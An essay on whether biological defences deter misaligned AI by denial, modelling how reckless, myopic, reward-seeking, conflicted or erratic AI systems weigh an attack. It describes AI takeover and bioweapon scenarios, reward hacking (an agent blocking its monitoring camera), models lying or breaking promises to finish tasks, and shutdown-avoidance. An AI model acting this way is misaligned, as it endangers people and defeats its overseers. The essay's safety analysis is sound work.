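# Deterring incoherent, reckless or non-strategic misaligned AI systems

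## How biological defences are meant to change a misaligned AI's choice

Biological defences are the equipment, buildings, monitoring systems and medicines that limit the harm from an outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments and philanthropists pay for them mainly to save lives once a disease is spreading. Some people who work on biosecurity now also argue that defences could deter an artificial intelligence (AI) system that had turned against people, because it would choose not to try a biological attack if it saw little chance of winning through one. This argument assumes that the AI weighs its chances, and leaves open how defences would affect an AI that does not.

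A misaligned AI pursues, or acts as if it pursued, goals that its developers and users did not intend. Hardening means making society harder to harm, here through protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, detection, medical countermeasures and controls on materials. Deterrence means getting an actor to refrain from an act by changing what it expects to happen afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, as a bank vault does, while deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence. Biological defences such as respirators deter by denial, because they can make an attack fail but do not punish the attacker.

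Using biological defences as a deterrent is already a familiar idea where the attackers are human. A Harvard report on biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) is titled *Deterrence by Resilience*. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from the same month that treats public health preparedness as a way to deter people who might use AI to make a weapon. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to AI attackers in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. He said an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding, with further attacks if the first fell short. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that an AI has no body to infect, and that the threat alone could give it leverage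 over anyone trying to shut it down. Snyder-Beattie replied that defensive measures could "at least help with a deterrence by denial strategy", but he did not spell out the calculation behind this modest claim.

### The best rogue option against the best alternative

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes when an AI would go rogue in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* By "going rogue" he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. In his account, an AI does this when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. How attractive the rogue option is to the AI depends on the odds of success and on three attitudes. Ambition is how much the AI values what it would gain. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which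 it tries and fails. The AI weighs the rogue option against its satisfaction with the non-rogue option.

He gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she must leave her old life and go on the run, and if she fails, she may face the police. Her employer could pay her better or hope that her upbringing keeps her honest. It could also secure the payment system, which would lower her chance of success without changing her greed or her conscience.

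Biosecurity is a measure of that last kind. In the seventh essay of the series, Carlsmith lists it under "restricting rogue options", as one way of hardening the wider world, along with cybersecurity and resistance to AI-powered manipulation. He uses "deter" only for punishment, which he opposes on moral and prudential grounds, so he would probably not call a stockpile of masks a deterrent, although it counts as deterrence by denial in the vocabulary set out above.

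### The rule, with numbers

An earlier post of Carlsmith's, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes explicit that the AI weighs its options in a roughly expected-value-like way, multiplying what each outcome is worth by how likely it is. On that assumption the comparison fits on one line. The AI attacks if

pG − (1 − p)L > S

where p is the chance of success as the AI believes it to be, G the value of success (after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path there), L the loss from failure and S the value of staying cooperative. Solving for p gives the break-even point, (S + L)/(G + L).

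Let G be 100, L 20 and S 10. The figures are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter. The break-even point is then 30/120, or 0.25. An AI that puts its chance of success, p, at 0.40 expects 40 − 12 = 28 from attacking and 10 from cooperating, so it attacks. If defences cut p to 0.05, an attack is worth 5 − 19 = −14, and a strategic planner does not attack. It is no friendlier than before, and it would choose to attack again if the defences lapsed.

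Smaller improvements may not deter the AI at all. If the defences had cut p only to 0.30, the attack would still have been worth 16 and the AI would still have gone ahead. Carlsmith holds that restriction does not have to be all or nothing to affect an AI's incentives, and in this example he is right in that partial hardening lowers the value a cooperative option must have to prevent the attack. Before the hardening, that option had to be worth at least 28 to the AI; at 0.30, 16 is enough. Partial hardening therefore makes it easier to reward cooperation, which is another measure he favours. But nobody knows G, L or S for a real system, so nobody can tell how far p has to fall.

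The rule also has to cover every rogue option the AI can think of, because Carlsmith compares cooperation with the best of them. If the value of the biological plan drops to −14 but a plan to break into computer networks is worth 20, the AI still goes rogue, using the network plan. Biological defences change whether the AI goes rogue only if biology was its best route or people have also defended the other routes.

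Much of the classic writing on AI risk doesn't weigh the gains from success against the losses from failure in this way, because it assumes a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. When the probability of success, p, is close to 1, the loss from failure barely affects the choice, and even a slight preference for power is enough for the AI to attempt takeover. Carlsmith thinks such a system is disturbingly plausible but not inevitable. The incentive argument for hardening applies to the other cases, where an attack might really fail.

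### What the defences are

Snyder-Beattie described his proposed measures in *The Four Pillars*, published in October 2025. The first pillar is personal protective equipment, above all elastomeric respirators. These reusable masks seal closely to the face and keep out about 99% of particles. If two people both wear masks that also filter outgoing breath, 99.99% fewer particles pass between them. He cites studies suggesting that protecting between 12 and 45 million workers would keep essential American infrastructure from collapsing, and he estimates that 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost less than one B-2 bomber.

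People have to take masks off to eat and sleep, so the second pillar, which he calls biohardening, protects buildings with air filtration, ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapours, and includes instructions that would let ordinary people convert a building within two weeks. The third pillar is detection through routine sequencing of genetic material, which isn't limited to a fixed list of pathogens. The target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world's population would have caught it. The fourth pillar is medical countermeasures such as vaccines, which arrive last because scientists can only make them once they know what the pathogen is. The first three pillars are meant to give scientists time to do this, and he thinks they might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. RAND researchers arrived at a similar set of measures, with air decontamination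 for all vital workplaces, sequencing of wastewater from ten major international airports, and trials of safe zones and protective equipment.

Snyder-Beattie counts controls on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as prevention rather than as one of the four defences. He calls prevention Plan A and was spending most of his budget on it at the time of the interview. These controls also lower an attacker's chances, but at an earlier stage.

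These defences might not worsen the odds for a very capable AI. Carlsmith expects that hardening the world against a superintelligence, a system vastly better than people at every cognitive task, would take superhuman help. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, debates a scenario in which misaligned AIs wipe out humanity with a bioweapon. He argues that the AIs people ask to build the defences may also be misaligned, and would work hard on every project except the ones that could stop them. Tom Davidson replied that a developer could ask human experts for their own list of promising projects and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what such an omission meant.

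Kokotajlo's objection is the stronger argument when the developer already trusts the AI, which is the situation he has in mind. It is much weaker against defences that people build beforehand with simple technology, because an AI cannot botch the design of a respirator that is already in a warehouse. Even so, the incentive argument is strongest for earlier and weaker systems, which are also the systems whose options Carlsmith is most hopeful about controlling.

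### Attacks that never happen and attacks that fail

Defences can reduce harm in two ways. The deterrent effect is the harm avoided because attacks are not attempted, and it depends on the AI's estimate of its chances of success. The blocking effect is the harm avoided because attempted attacks fail or do less damage, which depends on the AI's actual chances, whatever it believed. For example, a secret stockpile of masks would protect people during an attack but could not deter one. A convincing inventory for an empty warehouse might deter an AI for a while, but it would give no protection if the AI attacked anyway.

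*The Four Pillars* argues almost entirely for blocking attacks. Its central argument is that a pathogen has to enter a body before it can hurt anyone, and has to spread widely and make people ill before it can cause a catastrophe, which gives detectors something to find. These physical constraints apply regardless of who released the pathogen or what they were thinking.

In the running example, defences reduce the number of successful attacks both by blocking attempts and by deterring the AI from making them. If the AI faced the same choice a hundred times at p = 0.40, it would attack every time and succeed forty times. If defences lowered both its estimate and its real chance of success to 0.05, an AI that attacked anyway would succeed five times, so blocking alone would prevent thirty-five successes and deterrence would prevent the other five. Deterrence accounts for a larger share of the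 reduction when the defences are weaker. At 0.20, a little under the break-even point, blocking and deterrence would each prevent twenty.

Counting only successful attacks understates the value of deterrence, because deterrence also prevents attempts that would have failed, ninety-five of them in the 0.05 case. An attempt fails if the AI doesn't get what it wanted, but the outbreak could still kill a great many people before masks and vaccines contained it. Deterrence is therefore worth having even where blocking works well, and it matters whether a given AI can be deterred.

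### What the AI has to be like

Blocking needs equipment that works and people willing to use it. Deterrence needs several further things to be true of the AI.

1. It notices the defences. They have to figure in its picture of the world at the moment it compares plans. If it has never come across the stockpile, p stays at 0.40.
2. It judges them correctly. Carlsmith's earlier post assumes that the AI's view of its chances is at least decently calibrated, meaning that the odds it gives roughly match how often things turn out that way. An AI that underrates the defences will attack in the face of odds that ought to have stopped it.
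3. It cares about failure. More exactly, failing has to leave it worse off than never having tried. If S and L were both zero, the break-even point would be zero too, and any chance of success would justify an attack.
4. It looks far enough ahead. Carlsmith requires a time horizon long enough for the AI to gain power and then use it. For deterrence the horizon has to take in what failure would bring and what continued cooperation would have been worth.
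5. It keeps stable goals. Carlsmith's comparison is with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then does not. He is thinking of an AI that has to stick to a plan for seizing power. Restraint may ask for more steadiness than that, because an attack needs a consistent purpose only while it lasts, whereas the decision not to attack has to hold on every occasion.
6. It acts on its own conclusion. Being able to plan is one thing and being governed by the plan is another. A language model can write a decent business plan, Carlsmith notes, without choosing its words by predicting what they will bring about. A model could in the same way produce a sound argument against attacking and then attack.

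Several of these conditions (planning that drives behaviour, follow-through and a long enough horizon) also appear on Carlsmith's list of what makes an AI dangerous, so a system too incoherent to deter may also be too incoherent to take over the world. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that AIs, like people, can behave irrationally, but says that without a rational case for seizing power, it is much less clear why many different systems would converge on trying. This argument is persuasive for a long takeover campaign, but a single destructive act may need much less patience and consistency. An impulsive, short-sighted or reckless system could fail one of the six conditions and still attempt such an act.

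## Which systems fall outside the incentive argument

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats an AI's attempt to seize power as a rational choice based on a roughly accurate view of its chances, but notes that both assumptions can be relaxed. A non-strategic system is one whose harmful acts don't follow from a stable, long-term weighing of costs and benefits. Different kinds of non-strategic system affect different parts of the rule that an AI attacks if pG − (1 − p)L > S, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure and S is the value of cooperating. A reckless system puts L at or near zero. A myopic system discounts gains and losses that arrive late. A system fixated on its task assigns a low S if cooperating means leaving the task unfinished. An internally conflicted system has several sets of values for G, L and S, and an erratic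 system sometimes takes the option it values less. An AI can also be wrong about p, but a careful planner can make the same mistake.

In the running example, G is 100, L is 20 and S is 10, and defences cut p from 0.40 to 0.05. These figures are illustrative.

### Reckless systems

If L is zero, the break-even chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Hardening that cuts p to 0.05 still deters the AI, because a 5% chance of 100 is worth 5, less than the 10 it would give up by attacking. At p = 0.15, however, the reckless system attacks, while the original planner would cooperate. Deterring a reckless system therefore requires stronger defences, but it is still possible.

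The AI attacks at any chance of success above zero only if it also puts no value on cooperating. More exactly, the break-even point reaches zero when S + L is zero, that is, when the AI expects to be no worse off after a failed attack than if it had cooperated. A system can meet this condition without being reckless. Suppose an AI dreads deletion, so that L is 20, but believes its developers will delete it next week whatever it does, so that S is −20. It has nothing to lose by attacking, so better defences would not deter it unless they made success impossible.

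Developers can also raise S. With L still at zero, raising S from 10 to 30 lifts the break-even point to 0.30, so even fairly weak defences would be enough. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, is more optimistic about this approach where an AI's motives are short-term or easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* applies it to drives such as reward, approval and continued existence, which may cost developers very little to meet. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, also favours the approach but warns that it might make an AI less useful or strengthen any ambitious goals the AI has. It adds that the approach probably won't work indefinitely as AI systems become more capable.

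### Myopic systems

A myopic system gives little or no weight to outcomes beyond a short period, such as the current task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a standard formula from behavioural economics, V(t) = λ(t) · r(t), in which an option's value is its reward r multiplied by a weight λ that depends on the delay t.

Under exponential discounting, the weight on a reward falls by the same proportion with each period of delay. If an AI discounts by 10% a week, a reward a year away keeps 0.9 to the power of 52 of its value, or about 0.4%, so the prize of 100 is worth about 0.4. A guaranteed victory in a year would be worth less to this AI than the 10 it gets this week by cooperating, so a slow attack is unattractive even without defences.

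The same discounting makes delayed penalties count for almost nothing. Suppose a quicker act has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 30 at once, and failure brings a loss of 20 a year later. An AI that doesn't discount values the act at 15 − 10 = 5 and cooperates. The myopic AI counts the loss as less than 0.1, values the act at nearly 15 and goes ahead. A barrier that cut the chance of success to 20% would stop it, since the act would be worth only 6.

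So the timing of a defence matters against a myopic system. Controls on materials can disrupt a plan near its start, whereas vaccines arrive months later. An AI that wanted something quick, such as leverage from a credible threat, might get it before the slower defences had any effect. Myopia does have one advantage, because, as *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* points out, an outside party can win over a reward-seeking AI with a distant payout only if the AI cares about reward beyond its current task.

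Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens. It commonly weights a prize at delay t by 1/(1 + kt). If k is set so that the first week again reduces a prize's value by 10%, the prize of 100 a year away is worth about 15. At p = 0.90, the slow attack is now worth about 13, more than the 10 from cooperating.

Hyperbolic discounters also change their minds as a reward gets closer. Offered 10 now or 18 in ten weeks, this AI takes the 10, because the delayed 18 is worth only about 8.5 to it. But if it chooses twenty weeks before the first reward is due, it prefers the 18. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times. A hyperbolic AI might therefore sincerely plan to stay cooperative, then attack once it had the opportunity.

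It isn't clear that language models follow either curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted both to models' choices and found that a hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's, and that the fit improved as models got larger. It concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but its main analysis excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. For most of them, including several that reason before answering, the choices did not vary with delay and reward in the regular way discounting predicts. Such models may be better described as erratic than as myopic. However, choices between small hypothetical sums are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a task.

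### Why myopia does not guarantee safety

Some AI safety researchers have tried to make systems myopic, because an AI that never gives up reward now for reward later would seem to have no reason to bide its time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action based on all the rewards that follow it. Training with MONA counts only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the AI gains nothing by setting up a trick that earns reward several steps later. In one simulated environment, an agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera that monitored its work and then score twice, while the agent trained with MONA did not.

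The method removes an incentive for harmful plans that take several steps. It does not stop a single harmful action that earns a high reward, and the AI can still gain by misleading the overseer. Short-sighted training also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

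*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how a system that cares only about the present might still act as if it cared about the future. In its example, an agent can press a button that gains it 1 point now but makes the agent in the next round lose 10. A myopic agent should press, but it may refrain if it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It may then conclude that its predecessor pressed only if it presses too, so refraining leaves it 9 points better off. Uncertainty about its position can have a similar effect. If the loss instead falls on every agent after round 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being past that round also does better to refrain.

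Refraining from pressing is worrying in that example because a deceptive AI would give up reward now for reward later during training. For deterrence, though, refraining is encouraging, since an agent that presses is ignoring a delayed penalty. A nominally myopic system that becomes patient through reasoning would be better able to carry out a long plan, but threats about the future would also affect it more.

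### Reward-seekers and the length of an episode

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes more specifically how a short-sighted AI might arise. A fitness-seeker wants to do well by the standards that training and evaluation apply to it. The best-known kind, a reward-seeker, wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It may not mind being detected, because nothing after the episode matters to it. In the decision rule, its L is close to zero, and its S is the reward that honest work would bring in the same episode.

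How dangerous a reward-seeking AI is depends on how long it thinks the episode lasts. If developers reward it after it builds one small piece of software, it has no time to overpower anyone first. If it regards months of deployment as a single episode, a takeover becomes a more plausible way to secure the reward. Redwood Research therefore suggests assigning smaller tasks, although this makes the work less efficient.

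Some fitness-seekers want above all to remain in use. They would hide misbehaviour to avoid removal, but the threat no longer deters them once they are confident that nobody can remove them. Redwood's analysis also suggests that short-term goals might not last. An AI reflecting on mixed motives may end up favouring the long-term ones, because those motives give it more reason to preserve them.

Researchers disagree about whether training produces AIs that care about reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an AI trained with rewards need not value them for their own sake. In its account, training creates that motive if thoughts about reward were already guiding the behaviour that earned it. Similarly, a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward.

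Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. If the copies' coding styles differed in the direction the grader was said to reward, the model was favouring the grader over the other authority. This tendency grew between the early and late versions, while the model's preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

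The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour, which is good evidence that reward-seeking is a real type of behaviour. It doesn't show why the model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or pursues it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. A threat of later retraining might deter a model that is protecting another goal but have no effect on one that values approval for its own sake.

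### Systems fixated on finishing a task

In one test from the same experiments, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. Whether the model believed the grader rewarded completion at all costs affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one.

For an AI that cares only about finishing its task, S depends on whether it can finish honestly. Suppose finishing is worth 100 to it. While it can finish honestly, S is also 100, and no rogue option is better. If the honest route is blocked, S drops to zero. Admitting failure is then no better than trying a forbidden method and failing, so the AI will try the forbidden method if it has any chance of working. The same system can therefore look entirely safe on one task and impossible to deter on the next. This fits Redwood's observation that current models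 seem particularly likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they cannot succeed without cheating or lying.

Such a system would commit a biological act only if it saw one as a way to finish its task, which few tasks would suggest. Even then, defences could affect which method it chose, because it would still prefer the one most likely to succeed. Defences could not make it stop while any method remained, but its developers could, by giving it credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

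### Internally conflicted systems

Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue require only that some part of an AI's motivation concern outcomes in the world. An AI could therefore have one goal that favours an attack and others that oppose it, and different goals could prevail at different times.

A threat can deter an AI only if carrying it out would set back the AI's goal. The threat of shutdown can deter an AI that must keep running for years to achieve its goal, but it hardly affects one that will achieve its goal by the end of the day. Suppose that in 95 situations out of 100 the AI has the original values of L and S, and that in the other five a goal takes over for which both are zero. Without defences, the AI attacks all 100 times. Cutting p to 0.05 prevents 95 of these attacks, but the other five still happen, each with a 5% chance of success.

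Redwood Research describes several realistic versions of this. An AI might mainly want reward now but also have a slight interest in long-term power. The interest in power could lead it to undermine its developers when immediate detection was unlikely, because its dominant motive was too short-sighted for it to care about detection much later. Another AI might seek reward only while it thought it could be in training, so its other motives, good or bad, would have more influence once it was sure it wasn't. A warning that worked in tests might then address a motive that had little influence in deployment.

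An AI's individual actions can also have conflicting aims. Redwood considers an AI in which each action aims only at its own return, the discounted rewards that follow it. A penalty that fell only on other actions would not deter the current one. However, an AI could hardly take over the world in one action, and selfish actions may not cooperate. Redwood finds this little reassurance, because once some actions controlled the reward system, they could reward the others while giving up almost nothing.

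Developers can benefit when instances of an AI do not share a goal. A reward-seeking instance assigned to monitor another would gain nothing by covering up the other's misbehavior and might earn a reward by reporting it. Redwood Research therefore considers monitoring by copies of the same model more promising for fitness-seekers than for AIs that all share one long-term goal.

### Erratic systems

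An erratic system has ordinary values for G, L and S but doesn't always choose the option that they favour. A standard way to represent noisy choice between two options is

P(attempt) = 1/(1 + exp(−D/τ))

where D is the advantage of attacking, pG − (1 − p)L − S, and τ sets the amount of noise. When τ is small, the AI nearly always takes the better option. As τ grows, the probability of an attempt approaches one half whatever the odds.

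In the running example, D is 28 − 10 = 18 before hardening and −14 − 10 = −24 afterwards. At τ = 5, the probability of an attempt falls from 97% to 0.8%, which is close to what the strict rule predicts. At τ = 50, it falls only from 59% to 38%. Multiplying these figures by the chance of success gives the number of successful attacks. Per 100 opportunities, with p at 0.40 before hardening and 0.05 after, and with the AI's beliefs matching its real chances:

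| System | Attempts before → after | Successes before → after | Failed attempts before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict planner | 100 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 60 → 0 |
| Slightly erratic (τ = 5) | 97 → 0.8 | 39 → 0.04 | 58 → 0.8 |
| Very erratic (τ = 50) | 59 → 38 | 24 → 1.9 | 35 → 36 |

Successful attacks by the very erratic system still fall about twelvefold. Blocking accounts for a factor of eight, because it cuts the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.05, and the drop in attempts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore remains even though the AI is hard to deter.

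But hardening does not reduce the very erratic system's failed attempts, which number about 35 before and 36 afterwards, because many attacks that would have succeeded now fail. For the slightly erratic system, hardening prevents nearly all the failures as well. Since a failed biological attack could still kill many people, counting only successes makes the very erratic system look easier to manage than it is. Without defences, the very erratic system succeeds less often than the slightly erratic one because its noise sometimes leads it to cooperate, but with defences it succeeds nearly fifty times as often.

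The formula assumes that the AI has already narrowed its choice to attacking or cooperating, which makes a very noisy system look more dangerous than it might be. Real agents have many harmless alternatives. With 99 harmless options, each worth 10, and the same noise (τ = 50), the AI would attempt an attack about 1.4% of the time before hardening and 0.6% afterwards. Randomness alone is therefore unlikely to lead an AI to attack. The two-option formula is more appropriate for a system that keeps considering an attack without settling whether to carry it out.

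### Many copies and many decisions

A developer can run many copies of one model, and each may make thousands of decisions. If the probability of an attempt at each opportunity is q and the opportunities are independent, the probability of at least one attempt in n opportunities is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the slightly erratic system after hardening, q is 0.8%, so it would probably refrain on any given occasion. But over 100 opportunities the chance of at least one attempt is about 56%, and over 1,000 the expected number of attempts is eight.

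Much rarer lapses become likely at a large enough scale. If an AI attempted something harmful once in a million opportunities, a test with 10,000 trials would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, but developers should expect about ten attempts in ten million real opportunities. At p = 0.40, about four of those attempts would succeed. At p = 0.05, there would be about one success in every twenty million opportunities. Most of what a deployed AI does gives it no opening for an attack. Developers can lower n, the number of openings, by restricting access to dangerous tools and materials, and can lower p through hardening.

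Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such lapses before deployment. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, and found that the highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast behaviours, including power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer could therefore learn something about rare lapses before one happens, provided the test queries resemble those the model will later receive.

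The calculation for independent opportunities may be too simple for copies of the same model, which share weaknesses and may influence one another. A situation that provokes one copy may provoke thousands at once. Redwood Research suggests that an ambitious goal "might only need to arise once" if the instance that has it can pass it on through shared memory or messages. As an example of a trait spreading this way, it cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. If a goal spreads, one lapse could lead to many attempts, and the copies that adopt the goal might pursue it more patiently than the system where it began.

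## How coherent present AI systems are

If AI systems reliably became consistent planners as they grew more capable, the erratic, myopic and conflicted systems described so far would be a temporary problem, and the incentive argument would apply to any AI capable enough to be dangerous. Many writers on AI risk have expected something like this, based on an argument from decision theory.

### The argument from exploitation

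An agent with inconsistent preferences can spend money and gain nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. About to receive a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, which leave him with the slice he would have had anyway and a penny less.

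Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another strategy, keeping the first slice, does strictly better. He draws on a large family of theorems to argue that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it gave each outcome a consistent value, or utility, and weighted that value by a probability. The incentive argument's rule for when an AI attacks describes such an agent. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people might not be able to spot a powerful machine's lapses.

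The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this. Under the best-known candidate, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent counts as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything. Another candidate, the Complete Class Theorem, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms.

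Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to end exact indifference. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

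Such an agent also looks exploitable, because it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms with arguments like the pizza one, but as Thornley points out, the arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

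According to Harris's summary of Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that people could predict the behaviour of an AI that did maximise it.

Thornley is right about the theorems, but his agent is still fairly orderly. It avoids losing the dollar by following a demanding policy that requires it to remember which options it has turned down. A copy of an AI that starts each session afresh has no such memory of earlier sessions. Developers also have a commercial reason to train systems that don't cycle between the same options. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect capable AI systems to be orderly, though it doesn't guarantee that they will rank all options on a single scale.

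Preferential gaps would matter for deterrence. An AI that was exactly indifferent between attacking and cooperating would give up the attack after the slightest improvement in defenses. An AI with a preferential gap between the two might not, because a small drop in its chance of success need not make it prefer cooperating, and deterring it would then take a larger drop.

### Experts rank sixty entities

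Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted that intelligence brings coherence, because people seem to be the cleverest creatures and are full of contradictions. He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence (one person both made a list and ranked).

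One group of raters judged intelligence and another judged coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the second group gave lower coherence ratings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. Raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and lists several weaknesses. The raters agreed closely about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. A crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. His question also combined three ideas: whether an entity seems to optimise one fixed goal, whether its goals are consistent with each other, and whether it undermines itself. Someone who cares about family, work and chess has no single goal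 but can still weigh a threat.

Low coherence doesn't make an agent harmless. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 5. A system with a capability of 100 that applies only a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 20, so it is more dangerous despite being less coherent.

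### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely its runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, with both summed over a set of tasks. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

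If a model's code passes a single pass-or-fail test in a fraction m of its runs, the error is 1 − m, the squared bias is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so on one test it equals m, the pass rate.

| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
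| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that passes 27 times out of 30 has the same variance as one that passes three times but much higher error-incoherence, because it makes so few consistent mistakes. A model that never passes has an error-incoherence of zero, whether it is pursuing another goal or can't write the program.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025 and are now several generations old. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairing real software (SWE-bench). The models also answered questions about their attitudes to things like being shut down. Each model did each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the main measure was a logarithmic version of the same split, and other versions gave similar results.

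### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The clearest finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions a task took, for every model and type of task they tested.

Hard questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning. To check this, the researchers took runs on the same question and split them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions. However, a short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can plausibly support any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions, and anyone who reasoned about them at length might show it.

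Settings that allowed more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone doesn't seem to cause it. Perhaps the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in unusually long runs.

### Mixed results on model size

Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered the same questions. Larger models were more accurate throughout. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but rose on the hardest group, although that trend was noisy. As size increased, bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard ones, so it made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In general, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better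 than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They then let the models take 2,048 steps on their own from thousands of starting points, and measured how far from the lowest point they finished.

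Larger models finished closer to the goal, but their bias fell faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If large language models developed in the same way, they would tend to pursue the right goal unreliably rather than consistently pursue a wrong one. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because it had only one goal and the models were trained to copy correct examples of how to reach it. With no other goal to learn, the smaller models were biased because they lacked skill.

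### Averaging several runs

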